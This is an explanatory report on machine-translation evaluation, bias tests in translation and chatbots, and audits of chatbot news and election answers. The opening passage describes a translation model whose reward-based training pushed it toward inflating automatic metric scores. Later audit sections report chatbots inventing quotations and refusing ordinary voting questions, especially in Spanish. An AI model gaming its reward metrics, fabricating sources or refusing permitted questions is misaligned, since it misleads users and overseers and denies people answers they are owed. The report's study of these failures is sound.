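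The likely cause is its training, which used reinforcement learning with automatic scores from a version of xCOMET and an LLM judge as the reward. The automatic ranking combined five scores, including one from another version of xCOMET and two from LLM judges that used the same kind of prompt. Training had therefore pushed the model towards whatever raised those scores, including features of the text that people don't value. Training a chatbot on a reward model can have the same effect.

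The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

The model was still good for its size. It shared first place for Korean and Italian, and it was the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs. But it scored only 3.2 out of 100 in Egyptian Arabic, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, which probably explains such low scores. A metric can't penalise this mistake if its input doesn't specify which variety the user asked for.

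### The 2026 round

For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every submitted system except obviously bad ones, so that it would no longer use metrics to choose which systems to drop. It also planned to show annotators competing translations of the same text, the approach used in *Contrastive ESA* (2026).

Kanojia and colleagues entered a system that tested quality estimation. Seven models translated each document, MetricX scored the candidates without a reference translation, and software picked one, mainly by that score. People then judged the chosen translation. The table shows four of the seven models. For each model, the last column covers only the documents for which the software chose its translation.

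| Model | MetricX error score, all candidates (lower is better) | Human score, chosen translations |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |

MetricX gave its best average score to TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model, but people much preferred the translations the software chose from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Harder documents don't explain the gap. Compared with six strong competitors on the same passages, the entry scored 14 to 17 points lower where the software had picked one of the five open models, but was within about two points where it had picked GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Developers may have tuned some translation models on metrics from the same family as MetricX, which would make this a repeat of the previous year's problem.

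The 2026 judgements also included two kinds of human translation, for six language pairs. Translation from scratch had the highest average among 44 entries. *Post-editing*, in which a person who reads both languages corrects a machine translation, came eighth when Kanojia and colleagues counted every passage equally and second when they counted every document equally. Counting documents equally gives speech far more weight, because a spoken document was a single passage and a software document had up to 37. WMT didn't specify in its data release which method the official ranking uses.

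An LLM judge produced a very different order. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 and translations from scratch 13.3. One explanation in the paper is that such a judge is more tolerant of wording close to the source and penalises a human translator's freer choices. The annotators ranked translation from scratch first, which supports this explanation.

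### Kinds of hallucination in translation

Researchers distinguish several kinds of output that the source doesn't support. For the leaflet about the tablets, they might look like this:

- Detached: the output is fluent but has nothing to do with the source, such as "The hotel is close to the beach."
- Repetitive: the output repeats a phrase, as in "Take one tablet in the morning in the morning in the morning."
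- Wrong language: the patient asked for English and gets Dutch, or the German text comes back unchanged.
- Added text: the output contains something extra, as in "Take one tablet in the morning before eating, with plenty of water."

An English reader would usually notice the first three. The added advice about water fits the leaflet so well that they would find it only by comparing the translation with the German. An omission is just as hard to notice, although it isn't usually called a hallucination.

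WMT's results can't show how common each kind of error is. Annotators marked 561,481 errors in 2026, but the ESA method doesn't record the type of each error, so a hallucinated sentence and a wrong verb ending can look the same in the data if annotators rate both as major.

The early explanations come from research on dedicated encoder-decoder systems in the late 2010s and early 2020s. Much of their training data came from web pages that software had paired automatically, and some of the paired sentences were not translations of each other. A model trained on such pairs learns to produce output that need not follow from its input. Models also memorised the translations of some unusual sentences, and could reproduce one when given a slightly different sentence. Detached and repetitive output often occurred when the decoder made little use of the source. If the source is unfamiliar, the decoder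 can rely mainly on the tokens it has already produced, so a fluent but wrong beginning leads to more of the same.

### How the errors of LLMs differ

Some errors of general LLMs come from the instructions they receive. Kanojia and colleagues compared a plain request to translate with a longer prompt that first asked for an analysis of the text. With the longer prompt, Aya-Expanse-32B left its English analysis in 119 of 3,277 translations, which it never did with the plain request. EuroLLM-22B wrote 50 documents in the wrong script with the plain request and 453 with the longer prompt. Both models are small by current standards, so these counts don't apply to the leading chatbots, but they show that a prompt meant to improve translations can make a weaker model fail more often.

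LLMs can also damage a translation that was already correct. When GPT-5.5 was asked to produce the best possible version of the selected translations, it rewrote more than 99% of the documents. The share of numbers, web links and user names preserved from the source fell from 86.3% to 83.9%, and to 83.4% when the prompt also listed suspected errors. Kanojia and colleagues think that flagging a number makes the model more likely to change it even when it was right. A stricter prompt, which allowed only confirmed corrections, raised the share to 91.1%, though the model still rewrote nearly every document.

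General LLMs can also fail by refusing to translate. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists a set of texts for testing whether LLMs refuse, produce excess output or hallucinate when translating.

Older multilingual systems also produced output in the wrong language, but quality estimation can make this problem worse. In an early version of the selection described above, which combined two metrics, a language detector flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms about Indonesian. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian. Few models write Kazakh well, while many write fluent Russian, and the metrics receive no label for the language the user wanted.

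The fix was a penalty based on the language detector. If $x$ is a candidate's MetricX error score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score among all the candidates for the document, and $p$ is the detector's confidence that the language is wrong (zero if it is right), the new score is

$$F=\frac{\mu-x}{\sigma}-3p$$

For one film dialogue, with $\mu=8.42$ and $\sigma=8.21$, the best-scoring candidate was in Russian, with $x=1.65$. A Kazakh candidate had $x=2.58$. Without the penalty, the Russian text wins:

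$$\frac{8.42-1.65}{8.21}\approx0.82\qquad\frac{8.42-2.58}{8.21}\approx0.71$$

The detector classified the first text as Russian with full certainty, so $p=1$ and the text's score fell to −2.18. Across the documents, the penalty removed every translation the detector flagged. It also lowered the scores of some correct Indonesian translations that the detector had misclassified as Malay.

### Languages with more and less training text

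The WMT25 scores show how much the choice of model matters in a low-resource language, one with little training text. The annotators and scoring scales differed between languages, so scores are best compared within a column of the table.

| Translator | Czech to German | English to Serbian | English to Icelandic | English to Maasai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 82.8 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7 | 94.2 | 77.6 | 9.8 |
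| GPT-4.1 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 68.0 | not judged |
| Claude 4 | 88.8 | 90.0 | 47.8 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 | 74.8 | 16.5 | 3.0 |

In German, the small model Gemma-3-12B was 14 points behind Gemini. In Icelandic it was 61 points behind, and even Claude 4 was 30 points behind. Good results with a chatbot in German therefore don't mean that it is safe to use for Icelandic.

The Maasai scores are harder to interpret. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations largely unusable and note that systems often wrote Swahili instead, which belongs to a different language family. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the annotators hardly agreed with one another. Either the human translation was very poor or the scoring went wrong, so the scores are a weak measure of the machine translations' quality.

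Models can translate well even in languages with little training text. Gemini scored 94.9 in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, slightly above the human translation at 92.6, while Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 1.7. In the 2026 round, the entry by Kanojia and colleagues, which mostly used translations by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.0 in Armenian and 78.4 in Kazakh. The specialised model HY-MT1.5 wrote almost all of its Armenian and Kazakh documents in the wrong script.

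### Average quality and rare severe errors

Suppose one system scores 85 on every passage. Another scores 89 on 95 passages out of 100 and 9 on the other five. Its average is also 85:

$$0.95\times89+0.05\times9=85$$

The second system might be slightly better for browsing foreign news, but it would be much worse for a set of medical leaflets, because one leaflet in 20 would be close to useless.

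Real scores are just as uneven. In the 2026 entry by Kanojia and colleagues, half of the news passages scored 90 or more, but 7.7% scored below 50. Across all types of text, 15.0% of the entry's passages scored below 50, compared with 10.8% for human post-editing.

Post-edited translations had fewer errors overall than human translations from scratch, but slightly more major ones. Annotators marked 0.81 errors per passage in the post-edited translations, of which 0.36 were major, and 1.22 in the translations from scratch, of which 0.30 were major. The two sets covered partly different passages, so the difference in major errors may be due to chance or to the texts. However, it would also be expected if post-editors fixed awkward wording more reliably than they noticed changes in meaning.

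Even expert evaluation can miss severe errors that are rare enough. WMT25's annotators judged about 200 different passages per system in each language pair. If a system made a dangerous error in one passage out of 1,000, the chance that none would appear among 200 is

$$0.999^{200}\approx0.82$$

If a system made one dangerous error per 1,000 passages of 100 words, a hypothetical rate, the evaluation would probably record none. But at that rate, a service that translates a trillion words a month, as Google says its own does, would make about ten million such errors a month. Estimating the real rate requires far larger samples or audits of one high-risk use, such as hospital instructions.

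## Controlled tests for bias inherited from training data

Expert evaluation gives an average over many texts, so it doesn't show whether a system's errors affect some people more than others. A translation system could score well overall and still use masculine forms for most female engineers. To look for such patterns, researchers run controlled tests in which they change one feature of an input, such as a person's gender, name or dialect, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. If a difference recurs over many pairs, the changed feature is the likely cause.

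### A masked pronoun and two occupations

BERT suits this kind of test because it fills in blanks. A tester can mask the pronoun in front of two occupations and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". The numbers here are invented:

| Sentence | "he" | "she" | "he" ÷ "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (blank) is a plumber | 0.70 | 0.07 | 10 |
| (blank) is a nurse | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| (blank) is a (blank) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

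The model seems to lean slightly towards men even for nurses because it prefers "he" by 2.5 to 1 before it has any information about the job, as the last row shows, where the occupation is masked too. Relative to that baseline, "plumber" raises the odds of "he" fourfold, while "nurse" cuts them by more than half. Kurita and colleagues introduced this kind of correction in 2019 to separate a general default to men from a stereotype about a particular job, which can occur independently.

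Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested whether explicitly stating someone's gender overrides an occupation's gender stereotype. They trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 508 books, then trained a classifier to distinguish the model's vectors for female words, such as "mother", from those for male words, such as "father", with 92% accuracy. They applied the classifier to the occupation word in sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). It assigned the word the subject's gender 82.5% of the time when that gender was the more common one in the occupation, and 43.7% of the time otherwise.

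Their figures for occupation words without a feminine ending can be rearranged to show how often the vector fell on the female side:

| Who does the job | "The man is a ..." | "The woman is a ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly women | 60% | 60% |

Swapping "man" for "woman" changed almost nothing, but the occupation made a large difference. Feminine endings did have an effect. With a word like "directrice" ("female director"), the vector fell on the female side 83% of the time even in mostly male occupations.

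This finding concerns the model's internal numbers, not its written output. The vector for "plumber" doesn't have to contain the subject's gender, because a model could store that information in the vector for "woman" and retrieve it through attention. The Dutch model also learned from about 26 million words, less than 1% as many as the original BERT.

### How a 70/30 pattern becomes 100/0

Defaults like these start in the training text. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, traced them in OLMo, a language model whose developers publish all its training data. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%. They then had the model write about each occupation. The pre-trained model's output followed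 the counts closely but featured women slightly less often than the training text did.

Outputs follow counts because training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, as in the example of Australia's capital. Suppose that 70% of the sentences about doctors use "he" and 30% use "she", and that nothing else in the context settles the matter. A well-trained model will give the two pronouns probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. Now let it translate the Turkish sentence "O bir doktor", in which "o" means either "he" or "she". The result depends on how the software picks the words:

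| Decoding method | "He is a doctor" | "She is a doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| Most probable word | 100% | 0% |

If the tester replaces "doktor" ("doctor") with "hemşire" ("nurse"), and the training data pairs "nurse" with "he" 20% of the time and "she" 80% of the time, the output becomes "She is a nurse" every time, although the Turkish pronoun is the same. Researchers call this increase from 80% to 100% amplification.

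Picking the most probable word is a sensible way to avoid errors. If 70% of the doctors are men, always writing "he" is right 70% of the time, but all the errors are about women. Sampling "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but the errors are divided equally between men and women.

Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, measured amplification in German-to-English translation. Where the human translation had "she", sampling produced it 35% of the time and beam search 4%. The size of that gap is unreliable because they stopped training the beam-search model early to give both models the same BLEU score. They also used an older type of network instead of a transformer. But their fully trained models showed the same tendency, and it didn't always favour men. From English to German, beam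 search overused "sie", which is common because it can mean "they" and "you" as well as "she".

### Tests of gender in translation

In 2014, Londa Schiebinger pointed out that translation tools often defaulted to masculine pronouns. In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues released WinoMT, a test set of 3,888 English sentences that each mention a person by occupation and indicate their gender only through a pronoun. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues recount this history in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) and use WinoMT to test decoder-only models on Italian. In one sentence, an analyst consults a librarian "because she knows a lot about books". Italian has no neutral word here, so the translator must choose between the feminine "la bibliotecaria" and the masculine "il bibliotecario".

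Simple accuracy is a poor measure on such sentences, because a model that always chose the masculine form would get about half of them right. Manna and colleagues therefore paired each sentence with a copy in which "he" and "she" were swapped, and gave credit only if the model translated both correctly. They also made a version with "they", to find out which gender the model chooses without a cue. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models. Llama 2 is a general model from 2023, TowerBase is Llama 2 with more training on text for translation, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase with instruction tuning.

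| Model | Single sentences correct | Pairs correct | Masculine when the source has "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

The older encoder-decoder model mBART got 38.5% of the pairs right, so the newer design brought no advantage. These scores are somewhat too low, because the software that checked the Italian word's gender found none in 9 to 13% of cases and marked those cases as wrong.

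In one attention head, the weight on the feminine pronoun while the model wrote the occupation rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The largest increase came with TowerBase, even though its translations were no better than Llama 2's. Attention to a cue can therefore increase without improving the translation, though attention weights only correlate with what the model does.

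WinoMT's sentences come from templates. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) used more natural sentences from a speech translation corpus. A linguist marked each person in the English text as male, female or ambiguous, and then marked the gender in the Italian translations. "I am happy", for example, is ambiguous in English but has to become "contento" or "contenta" in Italian.

| English → Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
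|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous → masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous → feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Female → masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Male → feminine | 0 | 2 |

Rescigno and colleagues call the last two rows errors because the translation contradicts the source. They use "bias" for the first two because a masculine translation of any one ambiguous sentence is acceptable, but 215 masculine translations against 35 feminine ones is a clear asymmetry. The errors also favor the masculine. In one sentence, TowerInstruct described the same person with a feminine word for "dry" and a masculine word for "nice".

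Basque has no gendered pronouns at all, so it gives a translator even less to go on. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences, had 15 systems translate them into Spanish and most of those into French, and compared the results with employment statistics from the Basque Country. All the systems favoured masculine forms. The worst case was "housekeeper", an occupation in which 96.5% of workers are women. Averaged over the systems, the masculine form appeared about 24 times as often as the statistics would predict, which works out at roughly 85% of the translations. (The same calculation gives slightly over 100% for cashiers, so these conversions are approximate.)

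Each system's share of feminine forms partly reflected the actual share of women in an occupation. In Spanish, the correlation between the two shares was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. This correlation measures how closely the shares follow a straight line, so a system could score 1.0 and still use feminine forms only half as often as the statistics would predict in every occupation.

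Murillo and colleagues also reversed the direction to test whether Spanish and English sentences about women are translated worse into Basque than the same sentences about men. They found little evidence of this. Of the 60 comparisons of overall quality, five were statistically significant, where three would be expected by chance, and the five didn't all favour the same gender.

### Speeches from different political parties

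Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether LLMs translate some political groups' speeches better than others. Five LLMs translated 23,386 sentences from European Parliament speeches in all 420 combinations of source and target language among 21 languages, and the results were scored against the Parliament's own translations. Scores can't be compared between language pairs, so they ranked eight political groups within each pair, from 0 points for the worst-translated group to 7 for the best. If a model translated all groups equally well, each would average 3.5.

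On the COMET metric, the centre-right European People's Party averaged between 5.8 and 6.7 points, depending on the model, while the European United Left/Nordic Green Left averaged between 0.3 and 0.9. The large centre-left and liberal groups also did well, and members without a group did badly, so the divide was more between mainstream and outsiders than between left and right.

Rankings make small gaps look larger, however. When Llama 3.1 70B translated into English, the average BLEU score was 39.8 for the lowest-scoring group and 41.6 for the highest. The source language mattered far more. The same model scored 33.2 when translating from Lithuanian and 48.7 from Spanish.

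The comparison of languages is a controlled test because every sentence exists in all 21 languages. The comparison of parties is not controlled, since nobody can hold a speech fixed and change only the speaker's party. Parties talk about different topics, and Lerner and Yvon found that topic and party each had a separate effect. They recommend confirming the result with human judges before anyone acts on it. The study provides good evidence that some politicians get slightly worse translations, but weak evidence that their politics is the reason.

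### Stereotypes and dialect in chatbots

Translation systems default to men, but a chatbot can favor women. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 for short stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying their gender. They tested the pre-trained model and three later versions, produced by instruction tuning, then preference training, then training on tasks with checkable answers. The odds that a story was about a woman were 2.3, 2.8 and 3.1 times those of the pre-trained model, respectively. If the pre-trained model had written about a woman half the time, the final version would do so 76% of the time.

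In all but the most male-dominated occupations, women appeared more often than they do in the US workforce. The stereotypes nevertheless remained, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters the least. Part of the first jump may come from the prompts, because the pre-trained model had to continue an opening sentence while the others received an instruction.

Simple word counts don't explain this shift. In the instruction-tuning data, female words were only 7.7% more frequent than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were about men. Counts predicted the output of the original pre-trained OLMo quite well, but they don't reliably predict what a model does after further training.

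Gadhia and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt stated the person's gender. Before the later training, stories about women were slightly more varied in content than stories about men. Afterwards they were less varied, because the training had made the stories about men much more varied but had little effect on those about women. This difference is visible only when many stories are compared, whereas anyone can recognise an explicit statement such as "women make poor engineers" in a single output.

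*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned them by name, but made negative judgements when only the dialect of a text implied the writer's race. A developer who tested only prompts that named the group would have missed this bias.

These tests use a method from sociolinguistics called the matched guise, in which people rate a speaker's character from recordings of the same content in different dialects. For a language model, the pair might be "She usually works late" and "She be working late", which mean the same thing. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of such paired tweets either one at a time or together, with the dialect either named or left for the model to infer. The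 bias was greater when the model saw both versions. If a company has an LLM compare job applicants, a test that rates one application at a time could therefore underestimate the bias.

African American Language is also rare in training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that it makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because automatic quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately. Reward models often give it lower scores too, so preference training can make a chatbot even less likely to use it.

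### What should count as bias?

Much of the disagreement in this field is about the standard of comparison. One option is accuracy about the world, so several of these studies use employment statistics. By that standard, a translation system that makes the housekeeper female in 96 or 97 of 100 Basque sentences is unbiased. But the statistics vary by country, and because they describe groups, they can't show whether the housekeeper in a particular letter is a man. Gadhia and colleagues use US figures only as a reference point and don't think models should aim to match them.

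Rescigno and colleagues consider a system biased if it nearly always chooses the same gender when the source leaves it open, however common that gender is in the job. The best counterargument is that the masculine form in Italian and Spanish is also the traditional choice for a person of unknown gender, so some of the 215 masculine translations may be ordinary usage. Rescigno and colleagues deliberately don't treat the masculine as neutral. The grammatical argument is also weaker for whole sentences about one particular person, where readers are likely to picture a man.

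Lerner and Yvon instead examine quality of service, meaning whether the system works equally well for everyone. This avoids the argument about statistics, but it requires a reliable measure of quality, and automatic metrics may also be biased.

The standards can conflict. A chatbot that writes about female and male engineers equally often doesn't default to either gender, but it departs from the employment figures. Translation leaves much less room for dispute when the source states a person's gender, because translating "she" as "he" is an error. When the source doesn't state it, no single choice can be right for everyone, and it is more useful to ask whether the user finds out that the system guessed.

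### Remedies and their measured effects

Developers can balance the training data, for example by adding a copy of each sentence with the genders swapped. Manna and colleagues describe such methods as only partly effective and hard to apply to very large models. The OLMo 3 results are another reason for caution, since they showed a large shift in the output despite nearly equal counts of male and female words.

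Another approach avoids retraining and changes only how the software picks the words. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, made beam search keep versions of a translation with different genders, and chose among them using gender information from the source sentence. This strongly improved accuracy on WinoMT for three language pairs.

That works only if the source contains the information. For "O bir doktor", the software would have to ask the user or offer both translations. Offering both avoids defaulting to one gender in a short sentence, but a letter that mentions three people of unknown gender has 2³ = 8 versions, so asking is more practical for longer texts.

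Further training has had the clearest measured effect. Instruction tuning tripled the share of pairs that the Tower model translated correctly. It raised the model's accuracy for women from 22.6% to 52.0% but lowered its accuracy for men from 78.4% to 72.9%. The tuned model still chose the masculine form three times out of four when it had no cue. Training on the local language can also help. In the Basque study, the correlation with employment statistics was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.41 for Latxa, a version of the same model adapted to Basque.

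### Why checking one output at a time isn't enough

A reviewer who reads both languages could have caught the eight cases in which TowerInstruct turned a woman into a man, because the English contradicts the Italian. Each of the 215 masculine translations of ambiguous sentences is acceptable, and an even-handed system would also produce a masculine form half the time, so a single one is not evidence of bias. Over 250 such sentences, however, an even-handed system would produce about 125 masculine forms, and only rarely more than 141. A reviewer could correctly approve all 250 translations and still miss the pattern. Someone who reads only the translation has even less information, since "She is a nurse" doesn't show that the Turkish pronoun was neutral.

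Chatbot advice raises the same problem. Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to request a salary of $78,000, with sensible reasons, but advises a man with the same experience to request $80,000. Neither answer would look wrong to a reviewer who saw it alone. To find the gap, a tester has to send the same question many times and change only the name.

One pair of answers isn't enough, because sampling makes the answers vary anyway. If they vary with a standard deviation of $5,000 and roughly follow a bell curve, the woman would get the higher figure in about 39% of pairs despite the $2,000 gap. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed for each name is

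$$n\approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{5000}{2000}\right)^2\approx 98$$

That is about 200 answers for one question and one pair of names. Software can collect them in minutes, but nobody would come across them by reviewing conversations one by one. A company could also count the recommendations in its own records, but it would still need paired questions to find out whether gender caused the gap, because its male and female customers probably also differ in experience and occupation.

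## Audits and incidents in public use

The public uses finished products that combine a model with a search tool, the developer's hidden instructions and safety filters. An audit tests such a product from outside. Researchers ask it a known number of questions, or collect a known number of its translations, and check every output, so they can calculate an error rate. Incidents, such as a lawsuit over a chatbot's answer, become known because something went wrong. They can show how a false output got past the people who relied on it and how it harmed them, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the outputs that did no harm.

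### News answers checked by journalists

In 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries tested how chatbots answer questions about the news. The BBC led the work with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives the results. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

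Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems, such as a missing link or a link to a page that didn't support the claim, affected 31% of answers. Accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20%. Some answers had both.

The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not pick them for difficulty. But every prompt also asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do.

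The 45% depends heavily on one product. In this table, the last column comes from the counts in the report's appendix and leaves out misquotation:

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant problem but the fewest with a significant factual error. When misquotations are counted along with factual errors, the four chatbots are almost level, at 18 to 22%. Someone who tried to check the answers would therefore have done much worse with Gemini than with the others, though someone who simply believed them would have done about as well.

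Many of the factual errors were outdated facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer included the date of Francis's death, so an attentive reader could have spotted the contradiction. Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it, and its answer contained no such contradiction to alert a reader. In an answer about a strike in Birmingham, Perplexity listed two quotations that appear to be invented and a third that it had altered.

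ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o at the time and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Both are old models now, so the rates describe mid-2025. The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, and comparing the BBC's answers from the two rounds gives some idea of the trend. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the drop in problems is too large to be chance, but the drop in inaccuracies could be. The second round probably also had fewer questions about developing stories, which are difficult for chatbots.

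The broadcasters have an interest in the result. They complain in their report that chatbots draw readers away from publishers, and the journalists were partly judging how a competitor had used their employer's work. The chatbots' names were hidden, so the journalists could not favour one product over another, but they could still have been too harsh on all of them. The differences between chatbots are therefore more reliable than the overall level of problems found.

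### False claims as test questions

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on known false claims from its own database, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains. In each round, it puts ten claims to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request to write something that spreads it. In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard (2025).

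This near-doubling looks different once refusals are taken into account:

| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots gave more correct answers and more false ones because they had stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the change to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also led them to unreliable sites, including some that Russian disinformation networks had set up to mislead them. More frequent answering explains only part of the increase in false answers, because the false share of the answers given also rose, from about a quarter to about a third.

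The scores for individual chatbots are based on only 30 answers each. Euronews (2025) lists the share of false answers as 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Pi, a chatbot from Inflection AI. Claude gave three false answers and Gemini five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between Claude and ChatGPT, which gave twelve.

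NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate at just over 28% in a newer round, which covered 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, in January 2026. That may be an improvement, but NewsGuard uses claims currently in the news, and ten claims from one month may be easier than ten from another.

Few audits measure what people would find without a chatbot. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who researches how people verify information online, told NPR that a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine would be delighted. A 25% failure rate is bad for a reference work, but users may do worse without a chatbot.

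### Answers for American voters

Several organisations audited the same chatbots within a few months of each other before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Forum AI, a startup led by Campbell Brown, formerly head of news partnerships at Meta, ran the broadest audit. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports how four chatbots answered 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, health, the economy and consumer questions. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

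Forum AI's best-known figure, that 90% of answers about the elections were flawed, is much higher, but an answer could fail through a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source, such as a foreign state broadcaster. Nearly 36% of election answers contained factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). In the wider test, Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier, when the speaker was Adelita Grijalva. A reader would have found this error very hard to notice.

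AI models graded the answers, after Forum AI had adjusted these graders until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. ChatGPT's 9% is smaller than the graders' 14% rate of disagreement with the experts, so grading mistakes could change it considerably. They are much less likely to explain the gap between 9% and 41%. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data and said it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, which addresses the charge of bias but not the one about facts. The other three developers did not comment.

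A narrower test, on how to vote, comes from de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They consulted election officials about what voters ask, wrote 15 questions for each of ten states, and compiled complete answers from official sources before grading. In June 2026 they put each question once to six models, with web search switched on:

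| Model | Accurate and complete, English |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% |

Each percentage is based on 150 answers, so GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini could be due to chance, but Gemini's lead over Grok is too large for that. Of all the English answers, 16% were incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. Two of Muse Spark's answers gave Election Day as 4 November, one day after the actual date.

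De la Fuente and colleagues say that only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, could seriously mislead a voter. That figure seems too low by their own definitions. They counted an answer as incomplete if someone who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected, and that harms the voter just as much when every stated fact is true. On the other hand, they chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, where errors are more likely than in the country as a whole.

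In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. The answers often got the main point right but left out exceptions or details a voter would need to act on them. Models are trained on a great deal of Spanish text, so the gap probably has less to do with fluency than with what information about local rules the model finds and includes.

An audit for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested AI platforms using the exact wording of popular Google autocomplete searches. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of answers about voting rules and dates in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Only 5.9% could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated,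 compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gardner gives these rates by product, not by model version. Voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

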